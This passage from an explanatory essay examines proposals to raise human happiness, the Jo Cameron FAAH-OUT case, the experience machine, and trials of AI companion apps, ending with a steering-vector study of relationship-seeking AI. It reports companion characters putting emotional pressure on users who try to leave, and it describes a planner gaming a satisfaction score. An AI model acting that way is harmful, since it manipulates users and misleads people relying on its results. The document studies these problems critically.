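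Doctors who relied on the score could also pass over a better treatment for someone like Denys's patient. If Denys had found a second setting that removed her compulsions and gave her back four hours a day but left her in an ordinary mood, she might have rated her life at 9 on the first setting and 7 on the second. Going by the score, he would have chosen the first, and she would have gone on spending those four hours on her rituals.

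## Proposals to raise everyone's normal level of happiness

Synofzik and Denys each refused to keep a patient happier than normal. The British philosopher David Pearce thinks normal happiness is far too low. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto he published online, he argues that biotechnology should abolish suffering in all sentient life and that people should keep raising their ordinary mood until it surpasses anything they can feel today. He wants people to be born with this better mood, unlike the German patient, whose good mood depended on a battery.

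### Ups and downs around a higher level

Pearce's target is the hedonic set point. He doesn't want everyone to feel equally wonderful all the time. Mood would still rise and fall with events, but within a higher range, which he calls "gradients of bliss". These invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 10, show the difference for a parent on three days:

| Day | Mood now | Mood with a higher set point | Mood under constant bliss |
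|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding | 8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| An ordinary working day | 6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| A child in hospital | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 10 |

A parent with a higher happiness set point still feels much worse when their child is ill, while a parent in constant bliss feels no different.

A few people may already live roughly like this. Psychiatrists call them hyperthymic, meaning nearly always very cheerful without being manic. Pearce (2017) describes them in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* as energetic, productive and creative, and asks whether a whole civilisation might choose their temperament. Psychiatrists have linked that temperament to bipolar disorder, so copying it could be riskier than he suggests.

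Pearce turns to biology because he thinks better living conditions aren't enough. He says in Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* that people with today's genes would still suffer even in a recreated Garden of Eden. He also cites studies in which people paralysed in accidents were about as happy six months later as they had been before. This overstates how fully people recover. In a well-known 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, paralysed accident victims rated themselves less happy than a comparison group. In 2007, Richard Lucas used German and British surveys that followed the same people for years, and found that life satisfaction fell after a severe disability and mostly stayed down. If circumstances can lower satisfaction for years, the housing plan isn't pointless. Pearce's more modest claim, that social reform alone will never abolish suffering, is much easier to accept.

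### Electrodes, drugs or genes

Pearce considers three ways to raise mood, and the first is wireheading. He likes it more than most people do, because it harms nobody else and doesn't wear off. He also takes the rats' frantic lever-pressing as a sign of enormous pleasure, which Berridge's experiments on wanting make doubtful. He still rejects wireheading, for reasons that would hold even if the pleasure were real. Someone who feels perfect bliss whatever happens can't use their feelings to tell good events from bad, and has no motive to bring up children. Natural selection would therefore work against wireheading, and if everyone took it up at once, humanity would die out. In an essay that Qualia Computing's *Low-Dose Ibogaine for Hedonic Tone Augmentation* reprints in part, he adds that people expect they would no longer be themselves in uniform bliss. He doesn't rule out wireheading for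 a distant future in which robots do all the work.

The second way is a better drug. Pearce's favourite precedent is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of the patients became exceptionally happy, and according to Pearce the effect did not fade. But they were also recovering from a dangerous disease, and Pearce cites no comparison group. His ideal drug would resemble nicotine in that users would settle at a level they like, as smokers tend to, instead of taking more and more.

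Pearce prefers the third way, changing genes so that children are born with a high set point and nobody has to take drugs from infancy. He first proposed strengthening the brain's dopamine system, then its serotonin system, and finally using gene therapy to remove the genetic basis of suffering. Some people call this a gigantic experiment on children, and he replies that every conception is already an experiment with an untried mix of genes. That is true, but each conception produces a different mix, while a popular edit with a hidden fault would give millions of children the same fault.

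Nobody yet knows which genes to edit. Geneticists have linked hundreds of variants to well-being, but nearly all have tiny effects. Pearce's best evidence that a small genetic change could have a large effect comes from one woman.

### Jo Cameron

At 66, Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, had a thumb operation that usually hurts a great deal afterwards. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day, and the only painkiller she took after the operation was paracetamol. Her doctors were surprised and referred her to specialists in the genetics of pain.

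*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that Cameron had broken her wrist without pain. She had often cut and burned herself, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning. Arthritis had damaged her hip so badly that she needed a new one, but it had never hurt. According to *No Pain, FAAH-OUT*, she broke an arm roller-skating as a child and didn't realise until her mother saw it hanging strangely.

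She scored 0, the lowest possible score, on both an anxiety questionnaire and a depression questionnaire. Habib and colleagues describe her as happy, talkative and optimistic. She told them that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also often mislaid her keys and forgot words mid-sentence.

The explanation seems to involve anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH normally breaks anandamide down. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. She is also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA from a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting the same stretch out of one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells reduced the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. The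 stretch includes a sequence that normally boosts FAAH, and after the deletion the cells attached more of the chemical tags that silence the gene.

Cameron's son inherited the deletion without the weak variant, which suggests that she carries them on different copies of the chromosome, so that one copy of her FAAH gene is less active and the other makes a weaker enzyme. Her son feels less pain than most people but more than she does, as expected if both changes contribute. Cameron's blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects, and roughly three times as much of two related substances.

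Mikaeili and colleagues also compared Cameron's skin cells with those of four other women. The gene for BDNF, a growth factor linked to mood, was ten times as active in hers. The gene for ACKR3, a protein that removes the body's own opioids, was less than a tenth as active. Both differences would fit a life with little pain or worry. But the activity of 1,145 genes differed at least twofold, and with only one patient it is hard to tell which differences matter, or whether any come from the deletion. Skin cells may also be a poor guide to gene activity in the brain.

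The evidence about her happiness is even weaker. Plenty of people with ordinary genes score 0 on those questionnaires, which measure symptoms rather than how good life is. Cameron might have been cheerful anyway. The common variant does seem to affect pain in other people. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* describes a study of about 900 women in which those with two copies were less sensitive to cold. The study measured pain but did not test whether the women were happier.

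Many more people may have Cameron's combination of the deletion and the weak variant of the FAAH gene. In a collection of 2,504 people's genomes, Habib and colleagues found one man with a similar deletion. About a quarter of all copies of the FAAH gene are the weak variant, which suggests that roughly one person in 10,000 has the combination, or about 7,000 people in Britain. An estimate from a single carrier could easily be several times too high or too low. But if it is roughly right, either thousands of people like Cameron have gone unnoticed or the combination usually does much less than it did for her. Researchers could learn more about happiness by finding a hundred people with the combination than by studying Cameron's cells further.

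### Attempts to make a treatment

Drug companies were trying to block FAAH long before Cameron's case became known, but none of their drugs has worked well enough to sell. One of them, PF-04457845, blocked almost all of the enzyme's activity in patients with knee arthritis but didn't relieve their pain. Another, BIA 10-2474, killed a volunteer in a French trial in 2016, and researchers later attributed its effects to proteins other than FAAH.

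The results for mood are only slightly better. In a trial published in 2021, Mark Schmidt and colleagues gave 149 people with social anxiety disorder a FAAH blocker or a placebo for twelve weeks. Average anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, though 42% of those on the drug improved by at least 30%, against 24% on placebo. Having little FAAH from the womb onward may affect the brain in ways that a few weeks on a drug can't.

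Mikaeili and colleagues suggest targeting FAAH-OUT instead, but only as a starting point for future treatments. *Effects of Opioids in Cancer Pain*, a recent review, still calls blocking FAAH promising for cancer pain. Joshua Michael Sparks founded a company called the Far Out Initiative in 2023, after conversations with Pearce, to build on the Cameron finding, according to *An Update* (2026) from Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. In a statement that Clark reposted to a mailing list, the company claims that gene editing could reproduce Cameron's condition in people and livestock, and that existing drugs against FAAH and ACKR3 plausibly could too. Its known funds are small for these aims. Its Manifund page records a withdrawal of $50,000 and a remaining balance of $20.

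### The experience machine

Even if a treatment worked, many people would object that happiness isn't all that matters. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, such as brave or kind, and someone floating in a tank is neither. If you would refuse the machine even though it offered better experiences, something other than experience matters to you.

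Several experimenters have since asked people what they would choose. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, then asked if they wanted to leave it. When he said that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. Half chose to stay when he said that they were really a rich artist in Monaco, and a little under half when he said only that their real life was very different. If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should have left. De Brigard concluded that much of the resistance to Nozick's machine is status quo bias, a preference for the life one already has.

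The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to reduce that status quo bias. In his 2014 study, 84% of people refused Nozick's original offer, many of them for reasons that the story had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. He asked others to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and who now had to choose one for good. Neither option was the stranger's status quo, and a small majority thought the machine would be better for him.

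Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested something closer to Pearce's proposal. In 2018 they asked some people whether they would enter Nozick's machine, and others whether they would take an "experience pill" that would make their experiences just as pleasant. Only 29% accepted the machine, but 53% accepted the pill. When the pill would instead improve how well people functioned, 89% accepted it. A pill is less disruptive than the machine, so status quo bias could explain part of the difference. But someone who takes a pill also keeps their real friends and work, so Nozick could also cite the result in support of his view.

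None of these experiments can show whether hedonism is true, since a majority can be wrong about what is good for people. They do make Nozick's intuition a weaker reason to reject hedonism. They also suggest a test for objections to Pearce, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 for objections to human enhancement in general. Someone who thinks raising the set point would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why people happen to have the best level already. Evolution is a poor explanation, because it favoured moods that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those moods made them happy.

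Under Pearce's proposal, people would still live in the real world but enjoy it more, unlike people in an experience machine. Cameron, for example, brought up two children and held a job. Pearce's critics therefore need an objection that applies to lives like Cameron's.

### What bad moods are for

One objection to raising everyone's normal level of happiness is that bad feelings carry information. Fear keeps people away from danger, and guilt prompts them to apologise. Someone who never feels bad may not notice what has gone wrong.

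Pearce replies that the differences between feelings carry the information. In the table, a parent whose mood falls from 8.5 to 6 can tell that something is wrong, just as one whose mood falls from 6 to 1 can. Avoiding harm also doesn't necessarily require suffering, since engineers can build a robot that backs away from acid without feeling pain. He also points out that happy people tend to explore more and take an interest in more things, while depressed people often stop responding to events.

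Cameron's life supports both sides. She lived an ordinary life into her sixties without pain or fear, but she would have seen a doctor about her hip years earlier if it had hurt. She also noticed burns by the smell of her flesh, later than she would have by pain.

Small differences in mood also may not motivate people as strongly as large ones. The parent's mood falls only half as far after the set point rises, and on any scale with a top, raising the bottom makes the differences smaller. Pearce would have to make people more sensitive to small changes as well as happier. The escitalopram experiments suggest that this could be difficult, because the drug weakened the influence of past rewards and punishments on healthy volunteers' choices. In a city, the effect could be political. Residents who feel 8.5 in a mouldy flat can still see the mould, but they may not be annoyed enough to spend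 their evenings fighting the landlord. Or they may have more energy for the fight than miserable neighbours would. Nobody has been able to test this, because no one has an artificially raised set point.

### A society that stops looking after itself

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, worry that cheap, powerful ways of stimulating the reward system could lead people to stop working, having children, maintaining the things they depend on and even looking after their own health. The worst case would be a technique that spreads as knowledge, like a recipe, so that the police couldn't cut off the supply. It would seem harmless at first, tempt people towards ever stronger doses, and do its damage too slowly for anyone to raise the alarm before it was widespread.

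Turchin and Denkenberger think wireheading alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction, though it could contribute to a collapse that later led to extinction. Most people don't try hard drugs even when they know where to get them. Societies have usually had time to adapt to new pleasures, and people like variety too much to press a single button forever. The main danger is that new techniques could arrive faster than laws and customs can adjust.

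Their argument is a good reason to avoid crude wireheading, which Pearce rejects on similar grounds. It has less force against genetic changes, because people can't adjust their own genes whenever they feel bad. Turchin and Denkenberger also allow for "good wireheading" that would be pleasant but not too pleasant, and would leave people sociable and able to plan ahead, which is close to Pearce's ideal. A society that could edit mood might still drift towards the extreme if each generation of parents chose a slightly higher set point for its children.

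Yampolskiy observes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that people object to wireheading partly because wireheads produce nothing. Automation would weaken this objection, because wireheads would not burden anyone if machines supplied almost unlimited wealth. Any remaining objection would have to concern the wireheads' own lives, or the art, love and discovery that would be lost.

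### The hedonist's defence

A hedonist has reason to favor Pearce's version, because by hedonist standards a treatment that makes life feel better for decades is a success. The opioid plan failed because of tolerance, and brain stimulation caused mania in some cases. A lasting rise in the set point that left people able to think, work and care for one another would avoid both problems.

Even people who reject hedonism should find this hard to dismiss. We don't usually call a naturally cheerful woman's happiness fake because she inherited her temperament. If her enjoyment of her friends and work is a real benefit to her, it is hard to see why the same enjoyment would be worthless in someone whose genes a doctor had edited. On an objective-list theory, the person with edited genes has more of one good, happiness, and need not have less of the others.

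Consent is a harder problem for embryo editing, because an embryo has no earlier opinion to consult and the edit itself would incline the child to approve of it later. Unedited children don't choose their temperament either, so consent is a weaker objection than it first seems, but it still gives parents reason to avoid changes their child couldn't later reverse.

### Which version the score would choose

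The defense of Pearce's proposal depends entirely on the difference between a higher set point and constant bliss, the last two columns of the table, and the score ranks them in the wrong order. If satisfaction reports followed mood, residents with a higher set point would average 8 and residents in constant bliss would average 10. Pearce wants to preserve a milder form of the parent's distress about a child in hospital, but that distress would lower the plan's score. A planner that revised Pearce's version to improve its score would begin by removing such dips in mood.

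Food shortages caused by residents who stop working would lower the cruder plan's score only if the forecast extended far enough ahead and nobody else did the work. With robots to feed the residents and maintain the equipment, the average could stay at 10. The score wouldn't fall if the residents had no children either, since surveys don't count people who are never born. Yampolskiy describes the general danger that machines rewarded for human happiness could make people perfectly happy with the world as it is and skip the difficult work of improving it.

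Another problem is that residents can't answer higher than 10, even if they have the experiences Pearce promises, which are better than any that people can have now. If both plans brought everyone to 10, the plans would score the same, and the city would probably buy the cheaper one.

Pearce's preferred method is also too slow for the ten-year plan the city asked for. If the city edits embryos this year, the oldest edited children will be nine or ten when the plan ends, too young for a survey of adults. The method would not raise the score in that time, while a drug or an electrode could show results within months.

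A planner who maximized the average score would also abandon Pearce's moral priorities. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who thinks preventing suffering matters more than adding to happiness, so he would help a resident at 1 before making contented residents ecstatic. The average rises by the same amount whether one person goes from 1 to 5 or four people go from 8 to 9, so the planner would start with the four if they were easier to treat.

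## AI companion apps and their users' reports

The AI companion in the city's mood plan already exists, whereas editing embryos would take too long for its ten-year plan. Replika, Character.AI, Chai and XiaoIce all let users talk with a character that can act as a friend or partner for months or years. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts Character.AI's active users at 28 million and cites a survey in which nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

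AI companions make people feel less lonely in experiments lasting minutes or days. Studies that follow people for weeks or months are less encouraging, and some find that users end up worse off.

### What the apps do

Replika users set up a character and get to know it over time. Character.AI users choose among many characters, including fictional heroes, romantic partners, mentors and therapists, some designed by other users. Companions can also start conversations, for example by asking how the user is feeling. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that around half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Basic conversation is usually free, and the companies earn money from people who keep coming back.

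Many users feel heard, which psychologists define as the sense that someone has understood your thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. De Freitas and colleagues assume that a chatbot feels nothing, but its replies can still give this impression. Muldoon and Parke (2025) note in *Cruel companionship* that reviewers praise the apps for being non-judgemental, emotionally stable and available at any hour. A friend may be asleep, tired of hearing about the same problem, or inclined to disagree. In one survey that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their close friends, and only family ranked higher.

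De Freitas and colleagues also collected App Store reviews of five companion apps and ChatGPT. About 20% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave the app 4.7 stars on average, while the others gave it 4.0. This shows that lonely people use Replika and that many of them like it, but it doesn't show that the app made them less lonely.

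### Fifteen minutes a day

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness, using people recruited from a website for paid online tasks. For 15 minutes, each person talked to a companion called Jessie, talked to another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Another group talked to Jessie believing she was human. According to To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*, loneliness fell by 20 percentage points after people talked to the companion and by 19 after they talked to a person. It didn't fall in people who watched YouTube or did nothing. Those who talked to the companion also felt less lonely afterwards than they had predicted.

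The human partner was a stranger paid three dollars to type, so the result doesn't show that an AI companion is as good as a friend. The researchers analysed only 296 of the 601 people they recruited because the rest failed comprehension checks. Most of those excluded had failed because of one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included those people.

Another experiment, with about 1,500 people, tested why the conversations reduced loneliness. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a bot instructed to be useless had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one reduced loneliness slightly, and a helpful, friendly and empathetic one reduced it most. Feeling heard explained the reduction better than the bot's conversational skill did. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that neither confiding in someone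 nor being distracted explains the effect on its own. In another of its experiments, the companion still reduced loneliness when people were asked about it only after the conversation, so they could not have lowered a second answer because they remembered the first.

In a week-long experiment, people talked to the companion every day and felt less lonely after each conversation, but De Freitas notes that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. Suppose someone rates their loneliness at 60 out of 100 every evening, talks to a companion, and then rates it at 40. After a year of this, they would still start each evening at 60, even though every conversation had helped. A survey would record 60 or 40 depending on whether they answered it before or after the conversation.

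Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that the loneliest people benefited most, though high loneliness scores also have more room to drop. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the researchers' cautious claim of an effect "at least at the time scales of a day and a week".

### Two to six weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether the relief would last. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to act like a caring friend, some texted a fellow student they didn't know, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling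 did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so receiving empathy can't be all that mattered. Students were more likely to return empathy to a person than to Sam, and Li suggests that being able to support someone makes people feel that they matter. Students might also later have lunch with a fellow student. De Freitas objects that the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could explain why the human partners did better than Sam, but not why Sam did no better than a journal, which a poor memory might explain.

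*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person was given one of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three types of topic (personal, impersonal or open), making nine conditions. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. The first version of the paper reported small differences between the conditions, but a revised version reported no significant effects.

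Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. However, participants chose how long to talk, so someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and spend more time with ChatGPT.

A French trial comes closer to testing the city's plan, because it had a comparison group and measured life satisfaction. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. Those who talked to the AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. They also had more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking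 to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that people enjoyed the conversations. An evaluator that used ratings of the conversations to predict life satisfaction would have predicted a rise.

Participants were randomly assigned to talk to the AI or not, so differences in how lonely they were beforehand can't explain these results. But the task itself might, because spending time on personal matters every day could make people dwell on what is wrong with their lives, and the comparison group had no similar task. Participants could also use any AI tool, so the trial doesn't show what effect Replika in particular would have had.

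One trial of similar length had better results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, talks it over briefly and suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment or taking a walk. By week six, students with the app reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive feeling than those on the waiting list. Their sense of belonging grew and their loneliness fell slightly faster. The app had no clear effect on negative feeling, depression, anxiety or stress.

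Part of the app's benefit was preventing a decline. Scores on a general flourishing questionnaire fell slightly in the waiting-list group during the term and stayed level in the app group, so without a comparison group the app would have seemed to have no effect on these scores.

This evidence is promising but weak. The main tests gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of outcomes. Students on the waiting list had no alternative activity, so extra attention or the expectation of a benefit could explain some of the difference. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and holds shares.

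### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Its well-being score averaged six answers, on life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. The study also measured how large a part chatbots played in users' daily lives, how much users turned to them for companionship, and how freely users confided in them.

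People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to be heavily engaged a year later, and those who still were had slightly lower well-being than their earlier score would predict. The path from early engagement through later engagement to well-being had a coefficient of −0.03 for intensity of use, so someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would be expected, by this route, to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The coefficients for companionship and confiding were both −0.02. Early engagement had no significant link with later well-being apart from these paths.

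Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much of the association was accounted for by time spent with other people in person. At the second survey, one standard deviation more chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and one standard deviation less contact was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of 0.024 standard deviations. If the same figure applied to life satisfaction, again with a standard deviation of two points, the difference would be about a twentieth of a point.

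The paper's estimates cast doubt on its conclusion that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being. The part of the association between intensity of use and well-being that contact did not account for was −0.06. This part was not statistically significant, but it was more than twice as large as the part that contact did account for.

Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Happier people and heavier users were less likely to come back. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. The second average leaves out many of the happier people, so the difference may overstate how much satisfaction fell. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but it can't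 account for factors they didn't measure.

The researchers also did not randomly assign people to use Character.AI. They asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they measured final well-being. Someone who becomes depressed may stop going out and talk to chatbots instead, which would produce the same pattern. About half of the original users had been on the platform for more than a year, so the study would miss any harm or benefit from their first months.

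Yunhao Yuan and colleagues sought stronger evidence of cause and effect in *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026), a quasi-experiment using Reddit posts. Instead of assigning people at random, they matched people who had started engaging with AI companions to similar people who had not, and compared how each group's writing changed. Companion users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts afterwards, but they also expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people. They may have become lonelier or more willing to write about loneliness. A divorce could also lead someone both to download Replika and to write about being lonely, and matching on earlier posts would not necessarily detect the divorce.

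### Lost company, lonely users and app design

These studies differ in length, and they also tested different chatbots on different people. Some measured loneliness just after a conversation, while others asked about life in general. There are three main explanations for the poorer results over longer periods, and more than one may be true.

AI companions may replace contact with other people. The best evidence is an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference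 in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though nearly three in ten participants did not answer that survey. Mood and general well-being did not change.

More than 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so a chatbot may reduce human contact even if its user never treats it as a friend. However, the participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and people who give it up for two weeks may expect to become more sociable.

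Displacement could also explain the solitary dinners in the French trial, but a short daily conversation is unlikely to take up the time someone would have spent eating with others. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI might prolong brooding or reinforce grievances, making people less inclined to call someone or go out. A companion could also reduce contact by relieving loneliness. People normally seek company when they feel lonely, so someone who feels better after 15 minutes with a chatbot may not phone a friend. If so, the short-term benefit would contribute to the longer-term harm. Nobody has tested this directly.

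Lonely people may also be more likely to choose companions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries, which found that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots and that this may then make them lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that intense use was associated with low well-being among people with small social networks, especially those who mainly wanted companionship, while people who found their use meaningful scored well. High loneliness among companion users in a survey may therefore mostly reflect who installs the apps.

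Self-selection can't explain the French results, but whether people want a companion may affect whether it helps them. In another four-week trial, researchers asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a person for talking about personal issues, then had them talk to ChatGPT every day. The resulting paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), also reports that the support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. An average loss among French adults could therefore hide a gain for the minority who would have chosen an AI. The city's plan would also give companions to everyone who wouldn't choose one. If daily use changes what people prefer, their approval afterwards is weaker evidence that the plan was good for them.

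The apps' design may also matter. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms in which characters on all five put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave. One character claimed to exist only for the user, and another described grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment, such messages kept people talking longer. De Freitas thinks that they work partly by making users feel responsible for the character, and that people who look after a chatbot may have less care left for other people. An app without these messages might do less harm. But students who talked to Sam, which Li and colleagues had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, were still as lonely as those who kept a journal.

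The idea that companion apps displace human company has the strongest experimental support, at least among people who already have such company. Self-selection probably explains much of the loneliness that surveys find among companion users. The effect of design is harder to judge because none of these trials compared an app like Replika with one like Flourish. A British trial has, however, varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to form a relationship with it.

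### A wellness tool or a substitute friend

Sunnie and a Replika character are both friendly chatbots, but they serve different purposes. A conversation with Sunnie is meant to lead to something else, often with another person, and students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. People talk to a substitute friend, such as a Replika character, for the conversation itself, which has no natural end. In the first survey by Zhang and colleagues, the typical user spent roughly half an hour a day on Character.AI.

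The difference isn't always clear from the app itself. Flourish also gives out badges, counts streaks and sends reminders, and someone might use Replika to rehearse a difficult conversation with their sister. Asking whether that person then calls her is more useful than comparing the apps' features.

The same app can also affect two people very differently. Suppose a student talks to a companion every evening instead of eating with his flatmates, while an 85-year-old widow who can't leave her flat talks to the same companion during an hour she used to spend alone. Both feel less lonely afterwards and rate their lives a point higher. But the student has lost his meals with his flatmates, which his rating doesn't show, while the widow has a better evening and has lost nothing.

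Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, likewise thinks that companions could be valuable for isolated older people, even though they didn't make students less lonely. Osmonbekov describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but mentions no comparison group. In a survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Even if many of them were mistaken, preventing suicides could be the most important benefit of any companion app, and it would barely affect an average satisfaction score.

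The widow's case depends on nobody else being available to visit her. If the city cancels its visiting service because residents with companions no longer report being lonely, she will lose company too.

### After one day, one month and one year

If the city surveyed residents just after their first conversation, the companion would probably look like a success. Residents would be less lonely than 15 minutes earlier, and some might also rate their lives higher. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues can't show how much higher, because they measured loneliness and not life satisfaction.

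The French trial suggests that after a month, the city's average satisfaction would be below its starting level of 6.6. An evaluator that relied on the Flourish trial instead would predict that residents would feel slightly better, but Flourish is not the always-available friend in the mood plan. Ratings inside the app could still be excellent, since the French participants enjoyed conversations that left them worse off on average.

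After a year, a survey might not detect any change. The effect through in-person contact is about 0.05 points for a resident whose use is one standard deviation above average. In a survey of 1,000 residents, sampling error alone could easily shift the average by 0.06 points. The companion could still be harmful, because Zhang and colleagues compared heavier users with lighter and former users, not with people who had never had a companion. A yearly average also wouldn't show the distress some users feel when a company changes or withdraws their companion.

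A planner could raise the score by asking the satisfaction question in the app at the end of each conversation. This would also exclude anyone who had stopped using the app. About a quarter of the people in Zhang's second survey had stopped using chatbots.

Forecasts based on these trials also miss the effect on other people. When a resident stays home with an AI companion, the friend who would have come to dinner eats alone. Zhang and colleagues raise this concern, but a trial that surveys only the people assigned to a chatbot doesn't measure the effect on the friend. In a city where every adult has a companion, average satisfaction includes these friends, so it could fall further than the trials predict.

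## A month of daily conversation with a relationship-seeking AI

Replika and Flourish differ in too many ways for a comparison of their users to show how much a chatbot's friendliness matters. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, avoided this problem by varying the friendliness of a single language model. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. The friendlier versions were relationship-seeking AI: they joked, showed emotion, disclosed things about themselves and acted as if they were invested in the user. The other versions were cold and formal.

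### How they set the dose

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. A steering vector is a list of the same length. Researchers add it to the activations at one layer, which pushes the model's replies in a particular direction. Multiplying the vector by a number before adding it changes the strength of the push, and a negative number reverses it.

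Suppose the activations were only three numbers, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.8, and the steering vector was 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. With a multiplier of +1 the activations become 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6. With +0.5 they move half as far, to 0.25, −0.35 and 0.7, and with −1 they move the opposite way, to 0.1, −0.8 and 1.0.

Kirk and colleagues found their vector using nearly 16,000 examples, each with a friendly reply and a detached one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. They then applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0 the model behaves normally. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as the multiplier rose and stayed coherent.

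Kirk and colleagues could have used written instructions to set how friendly the model was, but users can undo those by asking it to act more like a tool. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that had only written instructions dropped by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. That test used multipliers of +1.5 and −1.5, which were stronger than any in the trial, so the trial's steering may have been easier to undo. The model with a multiplier of 0 was as easy to change as the instructed ones, which is one reason the main results compare the two friendly versions with the two cold ones.

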